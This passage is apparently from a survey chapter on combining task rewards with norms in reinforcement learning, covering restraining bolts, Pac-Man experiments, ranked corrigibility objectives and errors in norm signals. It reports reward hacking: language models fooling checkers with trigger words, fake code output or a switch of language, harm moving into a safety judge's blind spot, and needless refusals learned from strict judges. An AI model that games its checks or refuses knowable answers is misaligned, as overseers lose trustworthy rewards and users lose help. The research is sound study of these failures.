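These examples work because the robot has only a few policies, so one of the required weights is the largest. With infinitely many options, there may be no largest weight. Suppose the robot chooses how close to pass to the zone, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Passing closer saves time worth x points but causes x² expected violations. The ranking selects x = 0. With a penalty, the robot maximises x − λx², which is highest at x = 1/(2λ). A larger λ moves the robot further away, but no finite λ gives exactly zero violations,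 because the points gained per expected violation are 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Even with a few policies, a penalty may reproduce only the top choice of a lexicographic ranking, not the full order. Suppose the long way is safe again, and a robot follows C in a share p of rounds and B in the rest. The ranking places standing still above this mixture for every p above zero. A penalty gives the same order only if λ exceeds 3 + 6/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks, so no fixed λ works for every p. This is an instance of Skalse and Abate's theorem that no ordinary reward reproduces a full lexicographic ranking.

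### Ordered normative restraining bolts

The travelling merchant learned to obey norms from penalties that Neufeld and colleagues had set by trial and error. Their ordered normative restraining bolts calculate the penalties from a ranking:

1. The designer describes how each norm can be violated and ranks the norms. The task always comes last.
2. Each norm becomes a separate objective, which scores −1 for every violation. The agent therefore has one value for the task and one for each norm.
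3. The program computes the convex hull of the policies, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did, with a version of value iteration that stores a whole set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number.
4. From the hull it picks the policy that the ranking puts first, called the prioritised compliance policy. Such a policy always exists, even if the norms conflict.
5. A linear program finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.
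6. The agent trains by ordinary Q-learning with those penalties.

If V₁ to V_N are a policy's values on the norms and V₀ is its value on the task, the linear program in step 5 is

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to V₀* + Σ rᵢVᵢ* ≥ V₀ + Σ rᵢVᵢ + ε for every other policy in the hull, with every rᵢ above zero.

The asterisks mark the chosen policy, and ε is a small positive margin. The inequalities are linear because the values are already known and only the penalties are unknown. If every episode starts in the same state, the program needs to compare values only in that state.

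In the main test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The norms conflicted because the only way to the market passed through a dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the dangerous area to reach the market in time, but avoided another one where it could have collected more resources.

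The smallest sufficient penalties were 15.5 for the top norm and 57.5 for the second, so the less important norm needed nearly four times the penalty. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the norm, and that gain need not match the norm's importance. The merchant earns money at the market anyway, so the top norm presumably needed only a small extra incentive. The second norm's penalty had to outweigh the value of the resources along the dangerous route. Ranking the norms by the trained agent's penalties would therefore put them in the wrong order.

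Finding these two numbers took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the hull contains every way of assigning an action to each state, and the number of these assignments grows exponentially with the number of states. Each norm also multiplies the number of states, because its automaton has to record the relevant past.

A second test reused the "pacifist" norms. According to the linear program, penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods were enough, compared with the 5 and 120 that Neufeld and colleagues had set by hand.

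Having a separate value for each norm also allows norms to be switched on and off. In a third test, the merchant was forbidden to take wood, but after 15 steps a permission to take one load came into force. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the rest alone. Such a change may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull.

### Relaxing the ranking

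Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler designed their successor for neural networks, for which computing the hull is impractical. They also abandoned the strict ranking. Their example is a self-driving car that can either take its passenger to a destination or stay in the garage. Under a strict ranking with avoiding collisions first, the car stays in the garage if driving carries any risk. The agent can also ignore less important norms if complying with them even slightly increases the risk of violating the top norm.

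Their method trains agents with many different sets of penalties and keeps the set whose agents score highest on

ζ = E[G / r_max] + Σ b^w(i) × E[fᵢ].

G is the total reward in a game, and r_max is the highest possible total. The compliance score fᵢ for norm i is 1 when there are no violations and falls to 0 at the maximum possible number of violations. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The measure approaches a strict ranking when b is large and gives the task and the norms similar weight when b is near 1.

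For the courier with the 1% risk, the highest return is 12 and the most violations is 4. With b = 10 and a rank of 1 for the norm, the scores are:

| Policy | Task share | b × compliance | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stays put) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B (long way round) | 0.5 | 9.975 | **10.475** |
| C (crosses once) | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| D (every shortcut) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B wins for any b between about 1 and 200. Above 200, the robot stands still again. The measure divides the return by its maximum, so this range stays the same if the parcels become more valuable.

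The agents train on ordinary additive penalties, and ζ is used only to choose among the trained policies. The method therefore can't produce a policy outside the convex hull, such as the courier's compromise policy E, even if that policy would score better on ζ.

The search tried 100 sets of penalties for each group of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000. For each set, it trained five agents and tested them over 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with training runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. The search needs no model of the environment. On the merchant's map, the search and the linear program produced different penalties but the same policy.

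### Pac-Man under conflicting norms

The maze for the main experiments had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each one. A food pellet earns 10, winning earns 500, losing subtracts 500 and each step subtracts 1. The highest possible score was 1,795.

The researchers combined four norms:

- a prohibition on eating ghosts
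- a permission to eat blue ghosts, as an exception to the prohibition
- an obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100
- a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost

They tested two standard algorithms, DQN, which learns Q-values, and PPO, which learns a policy directly. The table shows the algorithm they had selected for each group of norms, averaged over 20 agents with 10,000 games each. Each arrow runs from the violations per game of agents trained without norms to those of agents trained with them:

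| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | – | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | – | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 3.71 → 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | DQN | 1.85 → 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat a ghost early | PPO | 0.73 → 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat a ghost early; eat no ghosts | PPO | early: 0.73 → 0.04; none: 3.64 → 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
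| Eat a ghost early; eat only blue ghosts | DQN | early: 0.65 → 0.17; blue only: 1.85 → 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Eat a ghost early; eat no ghosts; stand still after eating | PPO | early: 0.73 → 0.03; none: 3.64 → 1.10; still: 3.39 → 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The scores fall mainly because ghosts are worth up to 800 points in total. Where the norms conflict directly, the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. The PPO agent ate 1.03 on average, and more than one in 5.6% of games.

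In some cases, the choice of algorithm mattered as much as the penalties. Under the direct conflict, DQN failed to eat a ghost early in 41% of games and won only 18%. PPO made little use of the exception for blue ghosts, eating 0.73 of them per game compared with 1.8 without norms, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. A count of violations doesn't capture this excessive caution.

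The search for penalties was also imperfect. When Pac-Man had to eat a ghost early but could eat only blue ones, an alternative set of penalties cut DQN's violations from 0.17 to 0.08 for the first norm and from 0.21 to 0.05 for the second, while lowering the average score by only 41 points.

The same pair of norms shows the effect of b. The early-meal norm ranked higher, with a weight of b², and the other had a weight of b. As b increased, violations of the higher norm under the selected penalties fell only marginally, while violations of the lower one rose considerably. Neufeld and colleagues take this as evidence that a looser ranking gives better results overall. That is true if a few more violations of the higher norm are acceptable in exchange for many fewer of the lower one, and the designer makes that judgement in choosing b.

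### Learning from the screen and rival methods

In those experiments, the agents received a list of facts about the game, such as the ghosts' positions. In a further test, DQN agents instead received images of the screen, along with the state of each norm's automaton. They broke the ban on eating ghosts only 0.0009 times per game. When the ban had an exception for blue ghosts, they committed 0.10 violations per game, about twice as many as in the earlier experiments, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish.

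The obligation to eat a ghost early was harder to learn. Violations averaged 0.14 and the agents won only 65% of games, although the best trial had a violation average of 0.07 and a win rate of 86%. For the remaining groups, which combined this obligation with other norms, training failed to produce agents that played well. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay before the penalty. An agent that hasn't eaten a ghost is penalized only when its score reaches 100, whereas an agent under the ban is penalized as soon as it eats one.

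They also compared the bolts with two methods that correct an agent by logical planning, policy fixing and OFTEN-DEEPRL:

| Method | Eat no ghosts: violations | Score | Eat only blue ghosts: violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Bolts with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixing | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

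The bolts clearly did better on the simple ban. When the ban had an exception, OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO, so neither approach was clearly better. The bolts used more training games, but each training step was faster and they needed no model of the game. The comparison covers only two groups of norms because the planning methods need specially written models of the norms and the game, and their developers had already modelled these two groups.

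### Ranked safety objectives for corrigible agents

A ranking is also one proposal for making AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and shut them down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

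The setting is the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Nayebi calls the objective lexicographic, but it's a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with gaps between the weights large enough to imitate a ranking. If the task score never exceeds B in size, the conditions, besides α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0, are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

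α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅,

where c_min is a negative number that represents the mildest impact penalty. Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Only then does it maximise the task score.

These assumptions rule out the cases where large weights fail to reproduce a ranking. The bound B keeps the task from becoming valuable enough to outweigh the other objectives. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions. If B is 10 instead, the first condition requires α₁ to exceed 18.5, so the same weights no longer guarantee the ranking. The limit on c_min keeps the penalties for irreversible effects from getting arbitrarily close to zero, which would cause the same problem as the robot passing ever closer to the zone.

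Nayebi also allows for imperfect learning. The probability of a safety failure in one round is at most a constant times the error in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. Wider gaps between the weights make this constant smaller.

The extension to several rounds is much weaker than it appears. It assumes that every safety margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. But one of the margins is always smaller than α₄, and α₄ is less than a quarter of M because it is the smallest of the four safety weights. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives a reward two steps ahead at most about 1% of its full weight, whereas the agents in most experiments use a γ of 0.9 or more. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, it multiplies the error by more than 11,000 after five rounds.

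In a workshop version of the paper, Nayebi describes the result as a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game", which fits the single-round theorem better. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is measuring the five scores accurately, especially honesty and impact over tasks that last hours.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead represents the shutdown problem with a true two-level ranking, in which no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one. This removes the need for a bound on the task, but brings back the problem of an agent that sacrifices everything else for a tiny improvement on its first goal.

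Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, writes that the existing literature has no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. In Hudson's method, the agent pursues, one step at a time, the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates to its goals without penalty. Actually preventing an update then gives the agent no additional reward, so the method doesn't need a weight on corrigibility large enough to outweigh the task reward.

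In an interview published by Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms goes further by proposing to train AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, without separate moral values or even a goal of harmlessness. Nayebi's agent ranks its other goals below deference, so they can still influence its behaviour wherever the score for deference is wrong.

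## Gaps in the norm signal and how agents exploit them

A wrong score can mislead an agent under any of the five combination rules, because each rule relies on the norm signal to identify violations. The merchant that stalled for compliance bonuses and the cars that stopped early exploited the structure of a reward, but agents can also exploit errors in the signal itself. The harm an error does depends mostly on whether it follows a pattern.

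### Violations missed at random

If the courier's detector misses each crossing of the occupied zone with probability m, wherever it happens, a penalty of 5 averages 5(1 − m) per crossing. Crossing once gains the robot 3 points before the penalty, so it takes the long way only if m is below 0.4.

Under multiplication, a crossing leaves the return unchanged with probability m and otherwise multiplies it by c, so the average factor is m + (1 − m)c. With c = 0.5, this factor reaches 2/3, the level at which the robot starts to cross, when m reaches 1/3.

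| Combination rule | What the courier does when the detector misses a share m |
|---|---|
| Additive penalty, λ = 5 | takes the long way (B) while m is below 0.4, then crosses once (C), and takes every shortcut (D) above 0.8 |
| Multiplicative scaling, c = 0.5 | follows B while m is below 1/3, then C, and D above about 0.82 |
| Constraint, d = 0.5 | commits 0.5/(1 − m) real violations per round, up to D's four |
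| Constraint with d = 0, or a strict ranking | follows B for any m below 1 |
| Shield | keeps trying to cross, and gets through in a share m of rounds |

The last row holds if each round offers one choice, between B and C, and the shield replaces every crossing it detects with the long way. An agent that tries to cross then averages 9m + 6(1 − m) = 6 + 3m points, which is more than the 6 points for the long way whenever m is above zero.

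A designer who knows m can correct a penalty by dividing it by 1 − m. A compliance factor can't be made stricter than a gate, and even a gate has an average factor of m, so the robot crosses once m exceeds 2/3. A zero budget and a strict ranking work best, because C still shows some violations on average and B shows none, though the robot may need many rounds to notice the difference if the detector misses most crossings.

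Some evidence on budgets comes from *TraCeS* (2025), which trains constrained agents from labels that mark only whether a whole episode was acceptable. Violations stayed near or below the limit in four tasks when up to 10% of the labels were wrong, and rose modestly in some of them when 20% were wrong. Noisy labels can also make this method stricter, which lowers reward somewhat.

### Blind spots

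Suppose the detector never fires behind a pillar, where policy C makes its only crossing, but catches every crossing elsewhere. C then has a measured violation count of zero and earns 9 points, compared with 6 for the long way. The penalty and the factor leave C's reward unchanged, and the shield lets the robot through. Under the strict ranking, B and C tie on compliance, so C wins because it earns more. A zero budget also selects C. A budget of 0.5 leads to more violations. D has one hidden crossing and three detected ones, so the robot can use D in one round out of six and C in the rest without exceeding the budget. It then averages 1.5 real violations per round, compared with 1 for C alone.

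Making any of these rules stricter changes nothing, since B and C look equally compliant. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which the designer does observe the violations. An agent plans with a learned model that predicts no violation for either of two actions, although one of the actions always causes a violation. Real violations raise the multiplier λ after every update, but the penalty used in planning is λ times the predicted cost, which is zero, so the agent keeps choosing the harmful action.

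Researchers have built shields that account for errors in perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) permits an action only if it is allowed in every state that the perception system lists as possible. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate a range for each error rate from labelled data and track which states are consistent with all observations so far. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe enough for all error rates in those ranges.

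For the courier, suppose people occupy the zone half the time and the camera misses them in 10% of cases, with no false alarms. After one "empty" reading, the chance that people are present is still 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. A shield that requires 95% confidence that the zone is empty makes the robot wait. If nobody comes or goes, a second independent "empty" reading cuts the chance to about 1%, and the robot may cross.

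Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If the designer measured one average rate for the whole building, the camera's 100% miss rate behind the pillar would fall outside the range. Two misses there would not be independent either. The version of the method with the guarantee was also too slow for the largest test models, and the faster, sampling-based version has no guarantee.

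### False alarms

False alarms make a hard gate withhold the reward from compliant rounds. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a violation on 2% of the robot's moves, and the long way takes 50 moves. The gate then gives the reward in only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of compliant rounds, so B averages 2.2 points instead of 6.

The robot still earns more by delivering than by standing still, but the gate now favours short trips. A 25-step round that serves only the nearest customers earns 4 points if it avoids false alarms, which it does 60% of the time, so it averages 2.4 points. The robot would therefore drop the more distant deliveries.

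False alarms can encourage violations, because complying often takes longer and so leaves more time for false alarms. Suppose crossing the zone shortens the trip to 20 steps. The long way triggers one false alarm on average, so with a penalty of 5 it is worth 1 point, while C is worth about 2. With a factor of 0.5, C is worth 3.7 and the long way 3.6.

The long way also averages one reported violation per round, so a budget of 0.5 no longer lets the robot take it every round. Under a zero budget or a strict ranking, the robot stands still. The rules that worked best when violations were missed are therefore the most sensitive to false alarms. Random false alarms do little harm under a shield, because the robot can try again on the next step. But if the alarm always sounds at the same doorway, the shield closes that route permanently.

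Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, observed this caution in a planner that ranks its constraints strictly. The planner searches for a path by sampling candidates and discarding those that break the highest-ranked constraint, then the next. With exact distances to an obstacle and the edge of the workspace, it reached its goal without violating either constraint. With random noise added to the distances, it did not reach the goal in any of five runs. It also stalled with a learned distance estimate trained on only half the workspace. When the planner's model of its own speed was wrong, it instead reached the goal but violated constraints in three of five runs.

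Random errors of both kinds also slow learning. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, the average reward gap between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies this model of noisy rewards and predicts that learning slows while the gap is positive, stops when it is zero and reverses when it is negative. For the courier's gate, b is 64%, so the gap is 0.36 even if the detector catches every violation.

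Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors in language-model training. In one, a model's score on mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, whereas the formula predicts only slower learning.

### A definition of reward gaming

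The pillar and the random misses differ in what they let the agent exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of reward hacking, also known as reward gaming. Take a true reward and a proxy, the reward the agent actually receives, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

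J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true return. One of their examples is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can raise that reward while reducing the number of clean rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms.

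Let the courier's true reward be T − 5V. Because the detector misses violations at random, the measured reward is T − 5(1 − m)V. No two of the four original policies change order until m exceeds 0.4, so below that the measured reward is unhackable over those policies. This no longer holds if the robot can mix policies. With m = 0.3, C has a measured value of 5.5 and a true value of 4. A robot that takes the long way in four rounds out of five and otherwise stands still scores 4.8 on both measures. The measured reward therefore ranks C above this mixture, reversing their true order.

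A similar mixture exists for every m above zero. This illustrates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because training may never encounter the policies that make a pair hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test for proxies that track the true reward under some reference policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. With the long way as the reference, the courier passes this test at m = 0.3, where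 B is still the best policy, and fails it at m = 0.5, where C is the best policy.

### Which errors training amplifies

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, inserted errors into an otherwise correct checker for decimal arithmetic to see which ones a language model would exploit. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Wrongful rejections that followed a pattern also mostly delayed it, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repeated English words that fooled the language detector.

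Wrongful acceptances that followed a pattern did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, and its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the trigger was "python" instead, the model began to write imitation code followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

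Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. When those answers are worse, a common trigger causes collapse, while a rare one tends to die out because the correct part of the reward works against it.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the second made fewer errors at the start. Using a correct checker on every tenth step largely repaired the milder cases. Preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger.

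Agents do not exploit every systematic error in their reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines persistent errors that a real programming test suite makes on particular tasks, rather than errors inserted by researchers. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with leaky tests, the training reward rose by about 8 points without affecting performance on new problems, and wrongful acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. They conclude that what matters most is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

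### Training against imperfect safety judges

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with a norm signal. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On human-labelled examples, it passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) with high confidence, and never flagged a harmless answer with high confidence. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 answers. One of them would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's.

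They then trained two small language models with the judge. On harmful prompts, a graded reward equalled 1 minus the probability of harm, while an all-or-nothing reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A separate model estimated how often the judge rated a harmful answer as safe with high confidence. With the graded reward, this rate fell in all 11 runs, for example from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. With the all-or-nothing reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The increase was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts.

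Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed this. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two runs of each kind:

| Reward | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Graded | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| All or nothing | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
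| Graded, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model safer overall, even though more harm shifted to where the judge couldn't detect it. Lee and colleagues point out that 92% of answer groups had identical rewards within the group, and so no signal to learn from, while the rest had very large differences. The graded reward left 70–75% of groups without a signal.

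This finding counts against scoring a noisy judge in a few broad levels, an approach suggested by Chambon and colleagues' results on program speed. But Lee and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so three or five levels might work well. The size of the blind spot is also uncertain. In an audit of the graded runs, people judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses to be harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. Two frontier models, used as stronger judges, caught only one of the ten misses that the final human labels confirmed.

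A better judge did help in experiments on medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for meeting a written list of criteria. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger judges whether the model deserved the credit it had just started to earn on particular criteria. On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% when a weak judge gave the reward, but stayed between 15% and 21% when a stronger one did.

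Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the required claim. A better judge also can't make up for criteria missing from the list. Even after training with the stronger judge, the model beat its untrained version on the written criteria but lost to it when judges rated overall quality without the list. Its answers had become more thorough but less accurate and less concise.

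### False alarms and the willingness to answer

Wrongful rejections can make a model give up a whole category of harmless behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The norm in this case is just not to answer when unsure, but a safety judge that often wrongly rejects responses to one type of request could have the same effect.

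Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions, the model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had been able to name, but still named present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had retained the knowledge.

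To confirm the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a judge that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of questions about former capitals when the judge accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them all. When a similarly strict judge rejected answers at random, the model refused only 4–5% of these questions. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss, because the model refused less elsewhere. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

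When a lenient judge rewarded an individual wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A designer checking a norm signal therefore learns more from error rates for each type of situation than from one overall rate.

### Norm avoidance

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a norm even when the signal is perfectly accurate. Suppose the building lets the courier robot cross an occupied zone if its battery is nearly empty. The robot can use this exception in every round by leaving its charger early. V counts only non-compliance not covered by an exception, so the robot scores 9 points with no violations, and all five rules again select C.

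Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some people adopted dogs to get around the ban on going out. In another example, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange one in self-defence when next to it. Ghosts earn points, so Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ones.

In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm. An agent that then acts against the norm is avoiding it unless it has one of two excuses:

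- An outside cause defeated the norm, and no compliant route leads to the agent's goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and it had no compliant route that would have left the norm in force.

The formal wording appears to require both excuses, but the test cases accept either one.

To detect avoidance, the agent needs more than a violation count. For each norm, it receives a compliance signal C, which is −1 when it doesn't comply, and a defeat signal D, which is −1 while an exception applies. The violation signal is min(0, C − D), which equals −1 only when the agent fails to comply and no exception applies. The agent learns separate Q-functions for compliance, defeat, violations and task reward, and in some versions for reaching its goals.

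The Q-values for compliance and defeat track the worst value along a route rather than the sum. An exception can last for many steps, so a sum would make an agent look more responsible for a defeat just because it took a longer route.

The agent is responsible for a defeat if it chose action a when another available action x made the defeat less likely:

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

The courier robot fails this test when it leaves the charger early, because charging fully would have made the exception less likely to apply. The program records the failure for the rest of the episode and counts the later crossing against the robot. If the battery were faulty and no action could have helped, the crossing would not count against it.

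### Three ways to prevent avoidance

Alcaraz proposes three lexicographic objectives. All of them minimise violations first and then non-compliance for which the agent is responsible:

- Lex then maximises task reward.
- Lex-C next tries to reach as many goals as possible, then minimises all remaining non-compliance, and only then maximises reward.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm while taking the best route to another goal, provided it expected to comply fully on that route.

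The tests are six small maps without any randomness, each of which represents a different situation:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, and a car may then use the pavement | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but with a longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household uses less shared energy than it needs, so that it may buy extra from the grid | give up the extra energy | no | yes | yes | yes |
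| The household uses less because it shares energy with neighbours | share, then buy from the grid | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram waits for more passengers until it is late, because late trams may speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram waits to serve a busy stop and can then speed or shorten its next stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that maximises reward alone behaves as desired in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Where a method rates several routes as equally good, Alcaraz reports the worst of them. The results show that the objectives handle the situations Alcaraz designed them for, but not how well they would work in a large or unpredictable environment.

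### Avoidance and legitimate exceptions

The two energy cases show how hard it is to separate avoidance from legitimate use of an exception. In both, the household uses less shared energy and then buys from the grid, but in one, sharing with neighbours is a goal in itself. Similarly, someone who always wanted a dog does nothing wrong by walking it during a lockdown. Alcaraz accepts that others may disagree about the neighbours and suggests that those who do use Lex-C, which would share the energy without using the exception.

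Lex-O can make this distinction only because the designer has listed the agent's goals. A legitimate reason would count as avoidance if the goal behind it were missing from the list, and an overly generous list would excuse almost anything. For example, if "save electricity" were one of the courier's goals, the robot might have an excuse for leaving its charger early.

The test of responsibility also has no tolerance, so an agent is responsible if any alternative was even slightly less likely to trigger the exception. Learned Q-values are never exact, so small errors could make the assignment of blame almost random. Alcaraz suggests adding a margin for environments that involve chance, which brings back the problem of choosing the slack.

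The method also handles only one agent at a time, although Alcaraz notes that agents could defeat norms for one another. For example, if couriers may cross the zone whenever the corridor is blocked, a second robot could park in the corridor, and the first would then be allowed to cross without having blocked the corridor itself.
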